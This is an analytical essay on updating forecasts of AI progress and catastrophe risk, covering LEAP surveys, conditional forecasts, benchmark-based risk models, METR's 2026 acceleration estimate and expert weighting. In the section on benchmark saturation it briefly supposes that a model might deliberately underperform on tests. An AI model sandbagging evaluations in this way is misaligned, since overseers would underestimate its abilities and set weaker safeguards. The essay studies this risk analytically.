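LEAP's first wave also included a scenario question that would be difficult to interpret if the institute repeated it. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario as the best match for reality. The answers produced the 23% figure, which the institute later had to redescribe.

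*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raises two objections. The first is that the institute's original report left out the words "best match", although reality could match the rapid scenario best without containing everything in it. The second, more serious objection is that a share of votes is not a probability. Forecasters who expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give her an 80% chance of winning.

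Reading the question in these two ways would distort any update. Suppose an expert thinks the rapid scenario has a 60% chance of being the best match, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it is and 10% if it is not. She will answer 90% if she reports the most likely vote share, but 58% if she reports the probability-weighted average of the possible shares. If her 60% later falls to 40%, her answer will drop to 10% on the first reading and 42% on the second. The same change of mind would therefore appear as a fall of either 80 points or 16.

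The institute's November 2025 correction fixed the description of the result, but nobody can recover the missing probabilities from the answers. LEAP's later question about AGI is clearer because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If the institute asks about the scenarios again, it could repeat the old question for continuity and also ask for a probability.

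### Designing the next wave

Keeping the wording fixed means using the same definitions, question order, examples and answer format each time. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts notes that researchers have observed an effect this extreme only once and doubts that it applies to AI experts. The result is still a good reason not to add an example partway through a series of surveys.

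Some questions become outdated as AI improves. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 survey, even those they might have thought AI could already do, which kept the new answers comparable with the 2016 ones.

The main result should be the change among people who answered both times, as in LEAP's comparison. That comparison covers 264 of the 399 experts and superforecasters on the original panel, so the organisers should also publish the first answers of those who did not answer the second time. If they began with much lower expectations, the rise among the 264 may not represent the whole panel.

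Organisers should record when each person answers. On 8 May 2026, three days before LEAP's eighth wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Panellists who answered in April could not have considered that result, and with dates, organisers could check whether later answers differed.

Each person who changes an estimate should say why. They can choose from a short list of reasons: new evidence, further thought about old evidence, a different reading of the question, or a mistake in the earlier answer. Readers could then discount changes that came from reading the question differently. Anyone who chooses new evidence can also name the item that mattered most and give its likelihood ratio.

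The organisers also have to decide whether to show people their earlier answers. Hiding them adds noise, because few people remember what they said nine months ago, but showing them encourages anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have already seen. Suppose new evidence should move an expert from 5% to 10%, but in each wave she moves only halfway, in log odds, from her previous answer to her real opinion. She will report 7.1%, then 8.4%, then 9.2%. The second and third increases will look like responses to fresh evidence, even though none has appeared since the first.

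A sensible procedure is to collect a new answer first, then show the expert the old one and let them revise the new answer and explain the difference. The organisers should keep both versions. They could also show a random half of the panel its earlier answers from the start and compare how far the two halves move. The procedure is worth settling before LEAP repeats its catastrophe questions, because at probabilities as low as 0.3% or 2%, forgetting the old answer or anchoring strongly on it could easily hide the effect of real evidence.

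## Revision rules set in advance: conditional forecasts and risk models

Even after a survey is carefully repeated, people can disagree about whether the experts changed their estimates by the right amount. Experts can settle part of that disagreement by stating what they would believe after each possible observation, before anyone knows which one will occur. They then can't decide afterwards that an unwelcome result never mattered, and readers can see in advance what evidence would change the estimate and by how much.

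These conditional forecasts have to fit the experts' present estimate. If exactly one of several scenarios will happen, the law of total probability requires

P(catastrophe) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(catastrophe, given that scenario)

This is the martingale property again, and it means that a coherent forecaster's present estimate lies between her lowest and highest conditional ones.

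### Checking LEAP's conditional forecasts

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts how likely an AI catastrophe would be in two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The last column of the table below shows how probable the rapid scenario would have to be if these were the only two possibilities.

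| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 37.5% |

For 2050, the implied chance of rapid progress, r, solves (1 − r) × 1 + r × 5 = 2. It should be the same in every row because both scenarios describe AI in 2030, whatever the deadline for the catastrophe. The mismatch in the last row may come from the table's omission of a middle scenario, moderate progress, so it doesn't prove that the experts were incoherent. If slow progress has a 30% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20%, all three rows work out exactly when the risk under moderate progress is 0.15% by 2030, 1.4% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100. Each of these risks lies between the slow and rapid figures. Still, anyone who accepts the table and thinks moderate progress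 is at least as dangerous as slow progress cannot consistently give rapid progress more than a 24% chance.

Medians make the check looser still. In this invented panel, every expert is coherent, considers only two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 20% chance:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Second expert | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Third expert | 2% | 2% | 2% |
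| Median | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The medians are the same as LEAP's for 2050 and imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, a probability that nobody on the panel gave. As long as no expert thinks rapid progress is safer than slow progress, the overall median must lie between the two conditional medians, so finding it there is not evidence that the forecasts are consistent. An organiser should run the check on each expert's own answers.

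Anyone applying the rule in 2031 would first need to remove the risk from the years already passed. The 5% for rapid progress includes a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, so if none has occurred, the figure for 2050 should be 4/99, or about 4%. Under slow progress, it should be 0.9%. By then, experts will also know much more than how fast AI advanced. The 5% is an average over rapid futures with good and poor safeguards, so an expert who has seen which kind arrived should start from the conditional figure and update again.

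### Conditional forecasts and causes

The institute writes that moving from the slow world to the rapid one "implies a five-fold increase" in risk. The forecasts don't establish that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, such as how strictly governments regulate.

Suppose the risk is 6% under lax regulation and 0.5% under strict regulation, regardless of how fast AI advances, and that regulation is lax in nine of every eleven scenarios with rapid progress but only one of every eleven with slow progress. The conditional forecasts are then 5% and 1%, even though speed has no effect on the risk. LEAP's experts did argue that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, so some of the fivefold difference is probably causal, but the survey doesn't show how much.

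When revising an estimate, it doesn't matter whether rapid progress causes the higher risk or only accompanies it. Rapid progress would be a good reason to move from 2% to 5% even if it were only a sign of lax regulation. The distinction matters a great deal when choosing a policy. An organiser who wants a causal figure should ask about a change with an outside cause, such as a factory accident that halves the supply of AI chips for three years.

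### Choosing events that would change the estimate

Most events aren't worth writing a revision rule for, because they would barely change forecasts or almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues looked for more useful events with conditional trees, which link a chain of possible events to a final outcome and record how much each event would change the outcome's probability. In interviews of about an hour, participants gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. The links didn't have to be causal, and the interviewers didn't ask whether they were.

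The researchers scored each question by its value of information, meaning how much the answer would change a forecaster's estimate, averaged over the possible answers according to their probability. They express this as a percentage of the maximum, which can be read as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. On the earlier measure of uncertainty, p × (1 − p), the forecaster at 5% who would move to 12% or 2% expects the year's news to remove about 4% of the uncertainty. Learning which of LEAP's two scenarios came true would remove less, only about 1.5% of the uncertainty about a catastrophe by 2050, given a 25% chance of rapid progress.

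The scores are based on forecasts from eight superforecasters. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. A score of 3.6% went to the question of whether AI systems would, by 2030, do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. The best of the ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

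The ranking is more believable than the exact scores, because there were only eight forecasters and some of their judgements took a minute or less. A disaster with many deaths would be very informative, but anyone who waits for it gets the warning late. The worried experts and the superforecasters valued different questions, as in the adversarial collaboration, so a single list of triggers may not suit both groups. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters update as they said they would once the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

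### A condition that arrived early

The condition for one set of forecasts has already been met, or very nearly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

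Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model, tested in April 2025, could already match a group of top virologists. The experts' surprise is consistent with their forecasts. If treated as one person's beliefs, a baseline risk of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5% imply at most a 20% chance of the condition being met, and less if the risk without it is above zero.

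Taken literally, the rule moves the estimate to 1.5%. A critic could object that the test was easier than the experts had expected, so passing it means less than they assumed. This may be true, but people can say it about any test after an AI passes it, and a rule set in advance is largely meant to prevent that. It would be fairer to publish the 1.5% and then ask the same experts, separately, whether they stand by it and why.

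A rule also has to cover combinations of capabilities. In the study, several other capabilities raised the median by a similar amount, and AI had probably reached one of those too. Because the two results are largely evidence of the same thing, the experts would have needed to give a forecast for both together. Multiplying the odds by five for each, which gives about 7%, would count much of the same evidence twice. A rule has to cover safeguards as well. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to bypass the safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. A rule that mentions only the capability would still give 1.25% after governments and companies had dealt with most of the added risk.

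A revision rule can also fail to respond to an informative event that narrowly misses its trigger. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released them, so the event did not count. A rule tied to that question would have left every estimate unchanged, even though the suspension gave the forecasters evidence about what governments will do.

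### Risk models as collections of rules

A quantitative risk model combines many conditional forecasts, so a new test result can change the estimate without another survey. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one, with cyberattacks as the main example.

1. The modellers choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, most of which they discard as implausible or rare.
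2. They break the scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attempt usually has to succeed at several steps, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities.
3. They estimate each parameter for a world without useful AI, from past incidents and other records.
4. They pick an indicator for each parameter, at present a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems.
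5. Experts say what value each parameter would take if a given benchmark task were the hardest that AI could reliably solve. They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol.
6. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and multiplies them through, which gives a distribution of annual damage.

The fifth step creates the rule. In the invented example below, 100 criminal groups carry out ransomware attacks, and each successful attack costs $1 million. The benchmark's designers rate a task by how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

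| Hardest task AI can solve | Attempts per group per year | Chance of success | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% | $50 million |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 6% | $72 million |
| 1 hour | 15 | 8% | $120 million |
| 5 hours | 20 | 12% | $240 million |

If a new model solves the one-hour task and earlier models solved only the ten-minute task, the estimate rises from $72 million to $120 million. The scenario, the parameters and the experts' table stay the same. The computer uses the new benchmark score to look up new values in the table, then repeats the simulation.

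For each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws all the parameters from that expert. This keeps each expert's assumptions together and amounts to a linear pool with fixed weights. The experts do not give probabilities for the scores, so the weights cannot shift toward those who expected the new score, as they would if the organiser treated the pool as a mixture.

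*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In seven of them, the estimated risk was already higher with the AI of the time than without AI. Nine human experts worked through one scenario in full, and language models simulating experts estimated the rest. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

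These models are easier to test than a forecast of extinction. One ransomware model predicts that each group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Security companies that track such attacks should be able to detect an increase that large. But a risk model for a single scenario can't replace an estimate such as LEAP's 2%, because nobody has a list of scenarios that covers every route to a catastrophe.

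### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark saturates when AI systems solve nearly all of it. In the example above, a model that can solve the five-hour task produces an estimate of $240 million, and so does every better model. The estimate stops rising while AI keeps improving, and a reader could mistake the flat line for a stable risk. Murray and colleagues therefore choose only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. This helps only for a while, because scores rise as models improve. On Cybench, the other benchmark in their cyber models, scores went from about 20% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60% for Claude 4.5.

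Extending the curve past the hardest task would be guesswork, and the experts already disagree most in that range. The modellers can instead switch to a harder benchmark, but the experts then have to produce a new table, which can take each of them up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. It would be sensible to commission the new table when the best score passes an agreed level, such as 70%, so that the old and new tables overlap. If the estimate jumps when the benchmark changes, the organiser can see how much of the jump comes from the change itself.

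A score can also mislead before saturation. If developers train a model on the benchmark's own tasks, its score rises without a matching rise in ability. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every parameter that depends on the score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if modellers included the chance of such underperformance, it would matter more than any other parameter.

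### The Bayesian-network alternative

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an earlier proposal by Jackson and others. That proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Murray and colleagues also use one to combine the steps of an attack. Jackson's version represents the wider system, including defences, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold at which a government or company should act, for example by pausing deployment.

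The practical advantage is that evidence about any one variable can update the estimates of all the variables connected to it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI has made attackers highly capable and, independently, a 40% chance that defences are weak. A serious incident has a 50% chance of occurring in a year if both are true, 20% if only the attackers are capable, 10% if only the defences are weak, and 2% if neither is true. An incident then raises the probability of capable attackers to 73% and of weak defences to 66%. If an audit later finds that the defences were strong, the probability of capable attackers rises further, to 81%. A table that only maps benchmark scores to damage cannot incorporate either the incident or the audit finding.

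Bayesian networks can require many expert judgements. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Because data are scarce, a small network whose probabilities experts have thought about is probably more useful than a large one filled with guesses.

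### What should trigger an update

Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop of 22 experts, who thought that updating was one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Most current models assume one route of attack and one level of defence, although attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Modellers could build those changes in, which would require many more parameters, or they could revise simple models often. The participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

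A risk model reviewed only once a year would be out of date for most of that year. Evidence should therefore also trigger revisions, and the organiser can list the triggers in advance: a new AI model solves a harder task in the table, a benchmark approaches saturation, a serious incident occurs, or defenders adopt an important new safeguard.

Revisions should be triggered by a schedule as well as by new findings, because a quiet period is also evidence, but no event prompts a forecaster to account for it. If the forecaster at 5% raises her estimate after an alarming finding but never publishes the fall to 2% that a quiet year warrants, her figures will be too high on average. A scheduled review at the end of the year would prompt her to publish the lower figure.

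### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's timeline forecasts illustrate these problems. They combine a mathematical model with the judgement of individual forecasters, and the project planned to publish updates every quarter. Its April and August forecasts concerned the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

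| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none published |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none published |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, most of the change came from new data and new parameters. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted a new version of METR's time horizon and added results for three new models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

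To roughly estimate the effect of each change, suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks and a year of work is 2,000 hours. Reaching three-year tasks takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens the time by another six months at the new pace. The forecast also used Opus 4.6 in three ways: as a data point, as support for the faster trend, and as the reason for the lower requirement. This makes it easy to count the same strength twice, but the forecast didn't necessarily do so, since the model may have been impressive in ways that METR's tasks don't capture.

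In August, the model's structure changed more than its forecast dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so they added two other ways to estimate its arrival. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods. The three also began to simulate the time needed to train new models, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

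In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, thought that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. That quantity would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have given November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to other researchers, including Lifland, so his forecast and Lifland's rest partly on the same judgement.

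All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date in the full model, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only modest weight, because he chose the parameters for each method. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters, but may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Kokotajlo also moved his date one month earlier after comparing real events with the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

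The August update also redefined the dates to assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the April and August dates comes from the new definition and how much from new evidence.

### METR's estimate and the move to 2027

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending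 on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI alone. 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

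All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast has moved further, since his August median for the Automated Coder was January 2030 and he now expects AI to take over research as well as coding about two years before that.

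The forecasters reached the new dates partly by applying a rule they already had. Their model generates thousands of possible futures, and they applied Bayes's rule by keeping only those that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

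Filtering is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. Suppose the speed-up is 1.2 times in 70% of the simulated futures, 1.4 in 26% and 1.7 in 4%. A strict filter for 1.7 leaves only the last group. But METR might also have estimated 1.7 if the true speed-up were lower. If that estimate would be 40% as likely with a true speed-up of 1.4 as with 1.7, and 10% as likely with 1.2, the three groups should have revised probabilities of 33%, 49% and 19%. The evidence still favours earlier dates, but much less than under the strict filter.

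A result this unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone gave the model a weight of 90% and a rival 10% before METR reported. If the result had a 3% chance under the model and a 30% chance under the rival, their weights should now be 47% and 53%. Filtering keeps the original model and takes an answer from the part of it that has been tested least. Lifland and colleagues were right to run other methods alongside filtering and to look for reasons the model had been wrong, though they reached no strong conclusions.

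### Which changes a rule could have fixed

| Change | Could the forecasters have fixed it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Adding METR's results for new models (April) | Yes, by naming the data source |
| Shortening the doubling time (April) | Mostly, with a set formula for fitting the trend |
| Cutting the required time horizon from three years to one (April) | Only if they had said what would justify it |
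| Adding uplift and revenue (August) | No, but they could have kept publishing the old method's date |
| Assuming no deliberate slowdown (August) | Yes, by settling the definition at the start |
| Responding to METR's estimate (November) | Largely, because the model already gave odds for it |
| Doubting the model itself (November) | Only by agreeing when to reopen it |

The METR estimate was a good candidate for a rule. More than a year earlier, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had noted that AI developers already considered the automation of AI research a key capability to monitor. In August, the forecasters could have published their expected dates for a speed-up of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 times, and said how reliable an estimate would have to be before they acted on it. Readers could then have separated the effect of METR's number from that of everything else that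 happened that autumn.

No list of conditions covers every surprise, so a rule also needs a clause for when to abandon it. Forecasters could agree to re-examine the model whenever they see a result that it gave less than a 5% chance. A group that checks twenty independent indicators should expect one such result even if its model is perfect, so a review should not automatically lead to a new model. If forecasters do replace the model, they could publish the old rule's output next to the new estimate for at least one more round to show how much of the revision came from evidence and how much from the change of method.

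## Reweighting forecasters by how their short-range forecasts turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress from 2022 and 2025 have now resolved, and some forecasters were much more accurate than others. An organiser could give the more accurate forecasters more weight on questions that are still open, such as the date of AGI or the chance of a catastrophe. This would change the published estimate even though no forecaster had changed their mind. Whether the estimate should change depends on how well accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another, which risk analysts in other fields have argued about for decades.

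### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Experts answer the questions of interest and calibration questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the range into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

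Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, set out how to score the result. If sᵢ is the share of N true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have, the expert's misfit is

2N × [s₁ × ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ × ln(s₄/p₄)]

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a misfit at least this large by chance (approximated using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). If one expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten true answers, her score is 0.83. If another expert's intervals contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, half of the answers lie outside his 90% ranges, and his score is 0.014.

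An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also uses an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat background. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. If the first expert has an information score of 0.5 and the second has 1.5, the first gets 95% of the weight despite her wider ranges, or all of it if the cut-off is above 0.014. The combined forecast is a linear pool with these weights.

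### Do the weights work on new questions?

Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 expert panels on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting and the best single expert in 27 panels, while equal weighting did best in one. But these comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method would do on other questions.

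The quantities of interest are rarely observed, so researchers test performance weights on calibration questions they have held back. Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke's reply, *Response to discussants* (2008), split the questions in each of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

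Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why removing one question at a time may be an unfair test. Suppose two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads, and it lands heads and tails equally often, so they deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance instead of 50%. Likewise, if a head is removed, the combined forecast gives it only 32%. The objection is sound, but the example shows how much the weights can depend on a single answer. Cooke reports that removing one of ten questions often changes the combined forecast's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

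Later tests used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's review, and in 42 of the 49 in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). Luck does not plausibly explain these results. However, the advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. An organiser who mainly worries that AI experts are overconfident has less reason to accept worse calibration in exchange for narrower ranges.

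Performance weighting also made central estimates only modestly more accurate. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted pool of full distributions. So most of the improvement came from pooling full distributions, and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about another 12%. For AGI dates, collecting full distributions is an easier improvement than weighting experts by performance.

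Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are due to chance by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels almost never showed differences as large as the real ones. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others across a set of questions in one field, but not that their skill extends to other subjects. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field, and they advise organisers who can't find relevant calibration questions to give up this kind of weighting. Questions about benchmark scores are plausible calibration questions for forecasts of AGI timelines, but much less so for forecasts of the end of humanity.

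### The 2022 tournament, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The first three concern benchmark scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

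| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment, between 2021 and 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark.

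Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

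The institute found no significant correlation between a participant's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This limits what reweighting could do, because the change in an average is

correlation between weights and estimates × relative spread of the weights × standard deviation of the estimates

where the relative spread is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the relative spread is 1, a correlation of 0.1 moves the average by one point, and a correlation of zero leaves it where it was. With at most 169 people, the data could hide a correlation of about 0.1. The accuracy scores also covered many subjects, and many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, so the scores partly rewarded people who expected little to happen.

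Individual participants failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, and even their median did not clearly beat it. Reweighting cannot fix this weakness, because it only changes how much each forecast on the panel counts. An organiser could add the extrapolation to the panel as another forecast and weight it by the same rule.

### Scored forecasts since 2025

LEAP's early forecasts repeated the pattern. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three different ones between them, so the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest.

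In a spring 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems each with a million-dollar prize. The experts put the chance at 60% by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues, and 20% by 2030, according to the website Aigazine. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a result around 2054.

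On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several checking programs had accepted every step. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September.

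This counts against the LEAP experts, but only to a limited extent. If a forecaster gave 20% to an event that happened, the likelihood ratio in favor of a rival is at most 5, even if the rival was certain. If the forecaster had given 2%, the ratio could be as high as 50. The experts' 60% for 2040 counts against them even less, because the ratio is at most 1.7.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd, a LEAP panellist, had given a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics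 benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. He placed his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he did not fully recognise that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since, so weights based on his early record would penalise him for mistakes he no longer makes. The slower forecasters were also right about some things, since most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

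*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32.

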